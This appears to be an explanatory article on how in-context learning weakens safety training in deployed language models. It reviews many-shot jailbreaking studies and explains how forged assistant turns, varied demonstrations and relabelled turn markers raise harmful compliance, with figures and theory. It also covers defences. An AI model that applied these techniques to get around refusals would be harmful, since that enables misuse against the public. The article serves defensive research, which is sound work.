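# In-context learning as a source of runtime safety failures in deployed language models

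## How a released model keeps adapting

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or word fragment), and it writes answers, code or commands to other software by choosing one token after another. In-context learning is a change in the model's behaviour caused by the text it reads, without any change to its internal numbers. People often use it to show a model what they want without retraining it, but it also makes safety harder to guarantee. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and test them before release, but a released model keeps adapting to every conversation, document and stored note it reads, and some of that text can weaken the effects of its safety training.

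### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, an algorithm runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that it predicts each next token a little better. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant. Most companies publish little about either stage, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data and intermediate versions from every step for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities. The larger model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then another 100 billion that taught it to handle long documents. These three steps took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. Post-training,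 including repeated runs to find good settings, took about nine days.

Those nine days covered three kinds of training, and other developers use variants of them. The first, *supervised fine-tuning*, trains the model on pairs of a prompt and a good response, using next-token prediction as before. Preference training comes next. *Direct preference optimisation* takes a better and a worse response to the same prompt and shifts the weights to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. An older method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, first trains a separate model to score responses as human judges would, then trains the language model to earn high scores. The Olmo team finished with a newer form of reinforcement learning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model trained on, describes this form as replacing the learned scorer with a fixed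 rule. The rule might check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

In-context learning can also be the source of a model's trained refusals. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of making preference pairs for safety training. The first used a human-written refusal as the better response and the fine-tuned model's own answer as the worse one. The second added an instruction that made the model itself refuse, and used that refusal as the better response. The team adopted the second method, so training built into the weights a behavior that the instruction had first produced in context.

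*Safety tuning* is training after pretraining that makes a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Post-training also serves many other purposes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment that followed the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs, most of them for chat, mathematics, instruction following and similar tasks. CoCoNot, a safety dataset in that mix, supplied 10,957 of the examples (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs (about 1.5%).

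### What release fixes and what it leaves open

The developer stops training a model at release, and its weights no longer change. Safety testing concentrates on this final version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the company's test results for the last "snapshot" of the weights unless otherwise noted.

A model's answer depends on its *context* as well as its weights. The context is all the text in the model's input at a given moment. Given weights θ and context c, the model computes p(y | c, θ), the probability of a response y. After release, θ stays fixed while c changes with every message.

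Suppose someone gives a model four restaurant reviews, each followed by a number. The complaints, "The soup was cold" and "We waited an hour", are each followed by a 7, and the compliments, "Lovely staff" and "Best bread in town", by a 3. A fifth review, "They lost our booking", has no number. A capable model will write 7. Nothing in its training tied complaints to the number 7, so the rule must have come from the four examples, which researchers call *demonstrations* or *shots*. If the same person starts a new conversation without the four reviews, the model no longer follows the rule.

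The term "in-context learning" goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 model. They described training as a slow outer loop in which the model acquires a broad set of skills, and in-context learning as a fast inner loop in which it applies those skills to the task set out in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The researchers typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 demonstrations of a task, as many as would fit in its window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy rose from 64.3% with only an instruction to 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with as many as would fit. On many tasks, larger models gained more from the demonstrations than smaller ones did.

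The context window has since grown, from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023 alone, according to Anil, Durmus and colleagues in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. This leaves room for the attack in their title, a prompt with hundreds of demonstrations of harmful compliance. The term "in-context learning" has also broadened. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, count questions, instructions and dialogue among the contexts that can produce it, and contrast it with "in-weights" learning, which happens during training. The broad sense is the useful one for safety, since a deployed model rarely reads a neat list of examples.

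### What a deployed model reads

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) points out that a user's message is only a small part of the context that reaches the model. The *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the product, comes before the message. The product also sends back the conversation so far, including the model's earlier replies, because the model has no other record of them. The context also includes any documents the user attaches. If the model is working as an *agent*, using tools in a loop to carry out a task, each tool adds its results, such as the contents of a file, a web page or an error message. Many products also insert notes from earlier sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to save such notes when a user asked, but now saves them automatically.

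These texts have different authors and can conflict. When Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own work with Claude Code, they found single requests in which one instruction called for documentation as appropriate and another forbade comments in the code. The company has since cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models and measured no loss on its coding tests. This suggests that the models can fill gaps from the surrounding text, but coding tests would not detect a change in safety.

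An agent's context also grows through its own actions, because each one produces a result. On a long task, the results eventually outgrow the context window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the usual remedy, *compaction*, in which the model summarises the history and continues in a new window that contains the summary instead. In Claude Code, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant tool output, and the new window also includes the five files the agent opened most recently. Agents can also write notes to a file and read them later. A Claude model playing Pokémon kept tallies this way over thousands of game steps, and used its notes to continue after each context reset. After a few hours of such work, the model may have written much of the text in its context.

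A change of context can shift a model's safety results by a fair amount even when its weights stay fixed. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests through the API with no system prompt, and again as on the consumer site claude.ai, with a near-final version of that site's prompt. The share of harmless responses rose from 96.34% without the prompt to 98.54% with it, which cut the failure rate by more than half. In longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 69% of cases without the prompt and 90% with it (±9 points each). The prompt may not account for all of the improvement, because the API results mix runs with and without the model's extended "thinking" mode, while the claude.ai results always include it.

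In that comparison, the context made the model behave more as the developer wanted, but context can also have the opposite effect. Anthropic's reviewers found that the remaining failures clustered in requests framed as mock-ups, fiction or role-play, where the model produced content it might have declined if the user's harmful intent had been clearer.

### Three places where a change can sit

*Online adaptation* is any change in a deployed system's behaviour that comes from its use. The change may be stored in the context of a single session, in *persistent memory* (text from earlier sessions that the product adds to later ones), or in the weights. A system that changes its own memory, tools, workflow or weights based on its experience is a *self-evolving agent*.

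| Where the change sits | What it consists of | How long it lasts | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of one session | Messages, documents, tool results, the model's own replies | Until the session ends, or until a summary replaces the detail | The user sees the conversation but often not the system prompt; the company running the product can log the whole text |
| Persistent memory | Saved notes, summaries and past conversations | Until someone deletes or overwrites it | The user sees part of it; the company that stores it can see the rest |
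| Weights | Billions of numbers, which only further training alters | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public; the numbers are not readable as text |

The memory row leaves out the most complications. ChatGPT is a good example because its memory is so extensive. Since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the system has drawn on all of a user's past conversations as well as an explicit list of saved items. Users can open a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI warns in its help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that the summary can omit details and that the list of sources below a reply may not show everything that shaped it. Deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. To remove a piece of information for good, a user may have to look in the summary, the saved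 memories, current and archived chats, stored files and connected apps. So if the system has picked up something harmful, even the person it affects may struggle to find out what it was.

Changes to the weights are rarer and last longer. An ordinary conversation does not alter them, though it can be used to train a later model. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts if the user leaves the relevant setting on. Anthropic (2026), in its summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5, likewise lists feedback, bug reports and data that users have agreed to share as possible training material. A sentence typed today could therefore pass from a session into memory, and then into a successor's weights. The successor would undergo safety tests before release, whereas a new memory entry takes effect without them.

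### Teaching a behaviour and drawing one out

In the restaurant example, the model could tell a complaint from a compliment before it saw any reviews. The four demonstrations added only the link to the numbers 7 and 3. A context can *elicit* a behaviour the model already had, by showing which behaviour fits the situation, or it can teach the model something new. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose a term that covered both.

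Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave an influential version of the eliciting view in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They modelled the process as inference, in which the model works out which hidden concept the examples share and continues accordingly. The finding in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that random labels lower performance only slightly fits this picture, because a model that only needs to recognise the task can ignore the labels. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested recognising a task separately from learning a rule. They gave models random labels, which identify a task but teach no rule, and separately gave them meaningless symbols as labels, which teach a rule but do not name the task. Models of every size coped to some extent with random labels, but only large models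 did well with the symbols, and they improved as the examples accumulated. Pan and colleagues allow that this apparent learning might still be a more advanced kind of recognition. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) separately treats a middle case, in which the model combines familiar pieces in an unfamiliar way. The restaurant rule is arguably an example of this middle case.

Whether a context elicits a harmful behaviour or teaches it matters for safety because it affects what a tester could have found. An elicited behaviour was already latent in the weights during testing, and the right prompt would have exposed it. If the context teaches the behaviour, a tester could not have found it by examining the weights alone. Ordinary harmful compliance looks closer to the eliciting case. In one of the two Index SLM schemes, the response that training made less likely was the model's own answer,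 so the model could already produce it. Whether the same holds for other harmful behaviour is an empirical question.

### The assumption behind a safety test

Developers who release a model because it passed safety tests assume that it will stay safe in use. Let u(θ, c) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives an unsafe response in context c. A safety test estimates the average of u over the contexts that testers chose, but the public is exposed to the average over the contexts that users, tools and memories produce. The two averages will agree if the weights stay the same and the tested contexts resemble the real ones in every respect that affects behaviour. A developer can guarantee the first condition by not retraining the model. The second is much harder to meet, partly because the real contexts keep changing and partly because the model's own earlier outputs become part of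 them.

The assumption has some basis. Developers know that context matters, so they vary it in their tests. Anthropic tested single harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, and ran separate tests in which a simulated user tries to steer the model towards harm over many turns. Most conversations are mundane, and a well-written system prompt can make a model safer than its test score without one would suggest.

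*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that change through use, cautions that showing an agent can reuse its memories or skills is not evidence that the reuse is safe, unless the test also measures safety. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measured safety and found that agents became easier to attack after storing memories of only harmless tasks. None of the models tested returned to its initial level of safety.

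## How the number of examples weakens refusal

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In one of the simplest kinds, the attacker writes a list of demonstrations, which are other harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and puts the real request at the end. As in the restaurant example, the prompt sets up a pattern for the model to continue, but here the pattern is compliance. Researchers can add demonstrations one at a time and measure how refusal weakens as the list grows.

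### One to twenty demonstrations

Early tests used short prompts. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) took 20 requests from AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests, and obtained harmful answers to them by using an existing attack on Vicuna, a small open model. They then placed up to 20 of these request-and-answer pairs before other requests. OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with no AdvBench requests after one demonstration or none, 1% after five, 46% after ten and 81% after twenty. Vicuna needed fewer demonstrations, with compliance rising from 8% after one to 87% after ten. A small version of Meta's Llama 2 reached 58% after ten, the most that fit in its context window alongside a long system prompt.

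*In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* reports more mixed results. The attack worked on Vicuna and on Starling-7B, another small open model, and worked better when the prompt also imitated the special markers that separate a user's turns from the model's. It failed on Llama models. Adding examples made harmful answers more probable only up to a point, and the study judged those models safe even with a very large number of examples. Since Wei and colleagues had overcome a Llama model's refusals with ten examples, the result may depend on which examples the attacker picks and how the tester scores the answers.

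### Hundreds of demonstrations

Anil and colleagues' *many-shot jailbreaking* experiments, published in 2024, increased the number of demonstrations in the attack from tens to hundreds. The team generated the harmful answers with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added the target question and sent everything as a single prompt. This format presented the harmful answers as the target model's own earlier replies.

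Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude 2.0. For comparison, the team also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. All five models date from 2023. The tasks included requests for help with misuse, yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, and innocent questions, such as one about Cantonese opera, that were paired with insulting answers in the demonstrations. An automatic classifier labeled whether the model had refused each misuse request, and its labels matched human labels about 98% of the time. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Claude 2.0 in each category of misuse.

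| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Anil and colleagues report that the attack on Claude 2.0 does not work at all with 5 demonstrations and works consistently with 256. "Consistently" slightly overstates the result for violent content, where the model still refused most requests after 205 demonstrations, but success rates were still rising at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. Insults were much easier to produce, appearing in half of the answers after about 8 demonstrations and in over 90% after 256.

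On the psychopathy questions, about 128 demonstrations were enough to bring all five models close to 100%. This shows that the effect is not limited to one company's training, although saying "yes" to a psychopathic statement is very different from giving usable help with a crime. A second group within the team ran a better test of harm, using its own code and 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks. With 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests. The best attack that HarmBench had previously recorded against that model succeeded 2% of the time.

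### Which demonstrations work

Someone who wants dangerous information usually has no worked examples of it, so it matters whether demonstrations on other subjects also work. In tests by Anil and colleagues, variety seemed more important than a match in subject. They asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after demonstrations that covered only discrimination, and the attack failed. When they drew the demonstrations from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with matching examples. For most of the other categories, the mismatch made the attack less effective, but success still rose with the number of demonstrations.

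In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) later found no consistent advantage for mixed topics in newer open models. They suggest that their results may differ from those of Anil and colleagues because the demonstrations came from different sources. Kim, Lee and colleagues took theirs largely from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones with an unrestricted model.

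Anil and colleagues varied the layout of the fake conversation by swapping the "user" and "assistant" labels, translating them into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes shifted the model's initial resistance but hardly affected how fast it fell as demonstrations were added. If anything, the unusual labels helped the attack, possibly because safety training had not covered them. A filter that looks only for the standard labels would therefore be easy to evade.

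### The power law

Counting harmful answers can miss the early weakening of refusal. Claude 2.0 refused almost every request after one demonstration and after four, so the counts cannot show whether the three extra demonstrations had any effect. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured *negative log-likelihood* (NLL). For each harmful answer they had already written, they computed the probability that the model would produce it after n demonstrations, then took the negative logarithm. A lower NLL means a more probable answer, and NLL can change even while the model refuses every time.

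The results followed a *power law*:

NLL(n) = C · n^(−a) + K

Here NLL(n) is an average over many harmful answers. The exponent a sets the speed of in-context learning, because each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−a). C sets the height of the curve. If K is zero, C is the value after one demonstration, and Anil and colleagues use it to gauge how likely a model is to misbehave without demonstrations. The curve approaches K but never falls below it, however long the prompt. A positive K would produce the levelling-off that *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* found in Llama models.

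As an invented example, let C = 16, a = 0.5 and K = 0. The NLL is then 16 after one demonstration, 8 after four, 4 after sixteen and 2 after sixty-four. With natural logarithms, an NLL of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 14% for that exact answer. Now suppose safety training doubles C to 32. After 64 demonstrations the NLL is 4, or a probability of about 2%, so the model looks much safer. But the attacker can bring the NLL back to 2 by using 256 demonstrations.

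Anil and colleagues also found power laws in harmless learning when they tested the pretrained model underlying Claude 2.0 on six ordinary datasets, including general-knowledge and common-sense questions. This suggests that the attack uses the same ability that makes demonstrations useful. If so, a developer who weakened that ability generally would also make the model worse at learning legitimate tasks from examples.

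Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger exponent a and needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. Brown and colleagues likewise found that larger models gain more from examples on many harmless tasks. This pattern may not hold for every task. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues could fit results on two ordinary datasets using one exponent for all sizes, but the same formula did not fit the psychopathy questions.

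NLL is limited as a measure of safety because it tracks the probability of particular answers rather than the chance that the model will comply. Kim and colleagues found that the NLL of harmful answers fell steadily in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, while the model's compliance rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. A falling NLL is a warning that the context is affecting the model, but a tester still has to sample answers and read them to find out when the model stops refusing.

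### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law as models went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on general conversations. Both kinds of training raised C, so harmful answers became less probable at the start. The most important result is that neither kind reduced the exponent a, so each doubling of the number of demonstrations still lowered the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers by the same proportion. Reinforcement learning also tends to change how confident a model is in its preferred answers, which could distort the measurement, but Anil and colleagues found that this explained only a small part of the rise in C.

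They then trained models on the attack itself. In the supervised version, they wrote harmless answers to prompts with up to 10 demonstrations, trained a model on them, and tested it with up to 30. In the reinforcement-learning version, they took a smaller Claude 2.0 model and replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot attacks, so that a scoring model would penalise it for giving in. In both cases *C* rose again, *a* stayed almost the same, and *K* did not change significantly. The supervised training did flatten the curve for harmless answers, so examples of good behaviour no longer made good behaviour more probable, but examples of bad behaviour still made bad behaviour more probable.

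The invented numbers show why Anil and colleagues would rather see a fall or K rise.

| Change | C | a | K | Demonstrations needed to bring the NLL down to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
| Double C | 32 | 0.5 | 0 | 256 |
| Halve a | 16 | 0.25 | 0 | 4,096 |
| Raise K to 3 | 16 | 0.5 | 3 | No number is enough |

Doubling C only multiplies the number of demonstrations an attacker needs by a fixed factor, and the attacker may be able to reverse that increase. When Anil and colleagues combined their demonstrations with another known jailbreak, a phrase that makes each answer open cooperatively, harmful answers to requests about regulated goods became more frequent at every prompt length they tried. In the example, a trick that cut C from 32 back to 16 would reduce the number of demonstrations needed to 64 again. With a smaller a, each further reduction in the NLL takes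 more demonstrations. With a K of 3, the harmful answer would typically have a probability below 5% no matter how long the prompt became.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, present evidence that training can lower *a* after all. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks with 8 to 65 demonstrations, each attack ending in a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of these attacks used the model's real turn markers and half used invented ones. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve normal behaviour and the ability to learn from examples.

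After 48 demonstrations of insults, one of the two AI judges rated only 4% of the original model's answers appropriate, compared with 100% of the fine-tuned model's. On one set of harmful questions, fine-tuning raised the figure from 56% to 98%. Fine-tuning also removed the downward slope of the NLL on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 demonstrations. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original on a puzzle that required learning from examples in the prompt, so the fix did not seem to damage in-context learning in general.

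Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to the mixture of real and invented markers. The range of prompt lengths may also matter. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with as many demonstrations as they used in testing, while Anil and colleagues tested on prompts up to three times longer than any in their training data, which is a harder test of generalization. Training can evidently flatten the curve over the lengths it covers, but it is not yet known whether the curve stays flat at several hundred demonstrations or in a much larger model. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope could return in longer prompts, and suggest training on longer attacks if it does.

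### When a higher C may be enough

A higher C can still protect a real product, because the context window limits how many demonstrations an attacker can include. The demonstrations in the misuse experiments averaged roughly 300 tokens, so an 8,000-token window would hold about 25. With that many, Claude 2.0 still refused the great majority of requests. Anil and colleagues accept that raising C might be enough for a model with a bounded context. A developer who later lengthens the window removes some of that protection, even if the weights stay the same.

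The basic attack also requires access to an API, the interface for software developers, where the sender supplies the whole conversation and can make up the assistant's turns. Consumer sites such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai keep the history themselves and do not let users insert fake turns, but a user could still type an imitation dialogue into one long message. In the original Llama model that Ackerman and Panickssery studied, imitations with invented markers produced almost no harmful answers on three of the four datasets, but still produced many insults. They suspect that harmful answers were rare partly because the model was too weak to make sense of the unfamiliar markers. If so, a more capable model would be easier to fool this way.

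### Results on newer models

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that it built a defence against the attack into its new models, and that this neutralised even attacks with 256 demonstrations. Kim and colleagues later tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 50 clearly harmful requests, with a system prompt that only told it to be a helpful chatbot. The model complied with 4% of the requests after 256 demonstrations, which is broadly consistent with Meta's account. It complied with 78% after 512 demonstrations, which filled its context window of about 128,000 tokens.

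A smooth power law in the NLL does not by itself predict such a sudden jump, although the result resembles a model with a higher C and an unchanged a. Other results from Kim and colleagues suggest that refusals may become unreliable at extreme lengths, whatever the text contains. In their tests, compliance was high when the window was nearly full. It was 88% with 128 long demonstrations, 85% with 512 medium ones, 80% with 2,048 short ones, and 76% with 512 pairs of meaningless mock-Latin questions and answers. With only 128 medium demonstrations, which took up a quarter of the window, compliance was 4%. These tests used a system prompt that was itself a jailbreak, which makes the evidence less clear, but the 78% result did not depend on one.

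Model size did not reliably predict risk in these tests. With the plain system prompt and 512 demonstrations, the smaller Llama models refused every request while the largest one mostly complied. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, compliance fell with size, from 92% of requests for the 7-billion-parameter model to 22% for the 14-billion one and 4% for the 72-billion one. The trend that Anil and colleagues saw within the Claude 2.0 family evidently does not hold for every developer's models. Testers also cannot assume that a model that passes at 256 demonstrations will pass at 512.

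Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, resisted many-shot attacks better. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports many-shot attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, which had no training against them. On requests for help with misuse, the attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. The rate reached 25% when the researchers reworded the requests in the past tense, but they found many of those cases ambiguous, since a question about how people once did something can have a legitimate answer.

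The same team also ran a test without this ambiguity. They gave the models math problems and a block of text filled with demonstrations of wrong answers, such as replying 42 to every question, and instructed the models to ignore the block. Longer blocks made the attack succeed more often, but at any given length, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the models used more computation for reasoning. More reasoning did not clearly help with the misuse requests. It seems to help most when the rule is clear and the model only has to apply it.

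The evidence for models released in 2026 is less direct. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Neither random search nor expert guidance found any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both methods found them for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and expert guidance found about ten times as many as random search. Some companies have made their models much harder to jailbreak than others have. However, the count does not isolate the effect of adding demonstrations, and a model could score zero with the same exponent as Claude 2.0 if its C were high enough.

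## What changes inside the model as examples accumulate

The many-shot power law describes how fast harmful answers become more probable, but it does not explain what happens inside the model. Researchers have three main explanations. The demonstrations may act as evidence about which character the model is meant to play, reading them may work like brief harmful training, or safety tuning may change so little of the model that the demonstrations can easily undo it.

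### Demonstrations as evidence

Bigelow and colleagues give a precise version of the first explanation. They describe the model as if it were weighing two *latent concepts*, or hidden hypotheses about the text it is producing. Under one hypothesis, the answers come from a harmful persona, such as a psychopath. Under the other, they come from the usual assistant. Safety tuning makes the persona very improbable at the start, and the ratio of the two probabilities is the persona's *prior odds*. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration multiplies the odds by how much better the persona predicts it than the assistant does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so after N demonstrations:

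log posterior odds = b + g · N^(1−a)

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, a large negative number in a well-tuned model, and g is the strength of the evidence. If every demonstration counted equally, the second term would be g · N. Bigelow and colleagues discount this term to fit the power law, under which the model assigns later demonstrations a higher probability than earlier ones. An example the model already expected provides less evidence. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the discount.

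The probability of a persona-like answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the log posterior odds. As evidence accumulates, this probability follows an S-shaped curve that stays near zero, rises steeply and levels off near one. It passes 50% when the log posterior odds reach zero, which happens at the tipping point:

N* = (−b/g)^(1/(1−a))

As an invented example, let g = 1 and a = 0.5, and compare two models that differ only in their prior odds.

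| Demonstrations | Persona-like answers, prior odds of 1 in 1,000 | Persona-like answers, prior odds of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 16 | 5% | 0.005% |
| 48 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 96% | 2% |
| 191 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 97% |

The second model starts a thousand times safer, but an attacker needs only about four times as many demonstrations to make it fail. It also appears safe through many demonstrations before it fails. The large Llama 3.1 model's sudden jump in compliance between 256 and 512 demonstrations could reflect the same pattern, although the nearly full context window may also have contributed.

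Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They asked the model yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement, after showing it up to 128 examples answered as one of five personas. Three personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic, and the other two held nihilistic views. The team also added a *steering vector* to the model's *activations*, the internal numerical state it computes while processing text, to push them towards or away from the persona. The formula treats this push as a change to b. As it predicts, steering towards the persona brought the tipping point forward and steering away delayed it.

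On held-out data, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Results were similar for small Qwen and Gemma models and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which adopted the personas after only a few demonstrations. But only steering strengths were held out, and the formula had been fitted to every number of demonstrations at other strengths, so the correlation does not show that a tester could use short prompts to predict behavior on much longer ones. The formula also describes averages over 100 sampled prompts, so the model's behavior could shift earlier or later in a particular conversation.

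In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested forecasting on small models they had trained on artificial sequences. They fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. Their Bayesian formula had the smallest error, ahead of the power law. But when they fitted entire curves from seven publicly available Llama and Gemma models, most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. A non-Bayesian formula fitted about as well, so the researchers do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

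### Wolf and colleagues' theorem

If demonstrations are evidence, a developer might hope to push the prior odds so low that no prompt could overcome them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that this cannot work under certain assumptions. They score every sentence for some behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and make three assumptions about the model:

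- Its probability distribution over text is a mixture, P = αP₋ + (1−α)P₊, of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊. The weight α may be tiny but is greater than zero.
- The ill-behaved component has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, whatever prompt comes before.
- The two components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured in log probability, however long the text already is.

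The theorem then states that for any small number ε, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

In their proof, Wolf and colleagues construct the prompt by sampling sentences from P₋. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about e^β, so P₋ eventually dominates, however small α was. Evidence accumulates in the same way as before, except that later examples are not discounted. They also cover a version in which the evidence per sentence shrinks as a power law.

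For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With values of 20 and 10, for example, the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of about two in a billion. For ε = 0.1, the formula then gives a required length of 2.4, so three sentences would be enough.

The theorem shows that such a prompt exists, but not that an attacker can find it or that an ordinary user is likely to write it. Because nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, Wolf and colleagues built a substitute for their experiment on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave disagreeably, then sampled prompts from the copy. The original model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the estimate from their fitted values. The substitute made the attack practical, but building it required access to the model's weights and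 a collection of bad examples. The experiment also tested only disagreeableness, which is very different from giving detailed help with a crime.

The guarantee also covers only the next sentence the model writes, so a model could produce one bad sentence and then recover. It no longer holds if training completely removes the ill-behaved component or makes the two components indistinguishable. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that current training instead makes the components easier to tell apart. Their estimate of β was about five times higher for the safety-tuned model than for the pretrained one, which suggests that tuning may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

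Further theorems in the same paper show that a system prompt encouraging good behaviour delays the failure, and that the attacker's text must grow in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. Forged assistant turns may be so useful in many-shot attacks partly because they replace these refusals with evidence for the badly behaved component.

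### Reading as temporary training

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations and recorded the activations of a small Llama model and a small Qwen model at the final token. Each recording contained thousands of numbers, so they projected it onto a two-dimensional map. They had fitted the map's axes to harmful and harmless requests presented alone, so the two kinds fell in different regions.

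After one demonstration, the request lay in the harmful region, and the models refused it. Each increase in the number of demonstrations moved it further towards the harmless region, and after 16 it formed a separate cluster there. The order was consistent in both models, which supports a gradual change. But Chen and colleagues show this *activation drift* only in a plot. They report no distances and no comparison with harmless demonstrations of the same length, so some of the drift could come from the longer prompt or its repetitive format.

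They explain the drift as implicit fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on an example. The result is called the *gradient*, and the algorithm moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Chen and colleagues argue that reading N harmful demonstrations changes the activations for the next request as if the model had taken such a step:

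θ′ = θ − (η/N) · Σ ∇L(i)

Here θ is the original weights, η is the step size, and ∇L(i) is the gradient of the error on the i-th harmful answer. The actual weights stay the same. The argument draws on Dherin and colleagues (2025), who showed how the effect of context on part of a model can be rewritten as a small change to that part's weights.

Chen and colleagues estimate the effect on the activations with a *first-order approximation*. This replaces a curve with the straight line that touches it at the starting point, and it is accurate for small movements but less so for large ones. Under this approximation, the activations move along a line set by the average gradient of the harmful examples.

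Chen and colleagues' derivation defines the new activations as the result of a gradient step and then calculates where that step leads. It does not show that reading the demonstrations produces the same step, so it does not establish the equivalence they claim. The evidence for that equivalence is the earlier theory and the general direction of the drift. The approximation also requires a small step, so it is least reliable for successful attacks, which most need explaining and which change the model's answer from a refusal to compliance.

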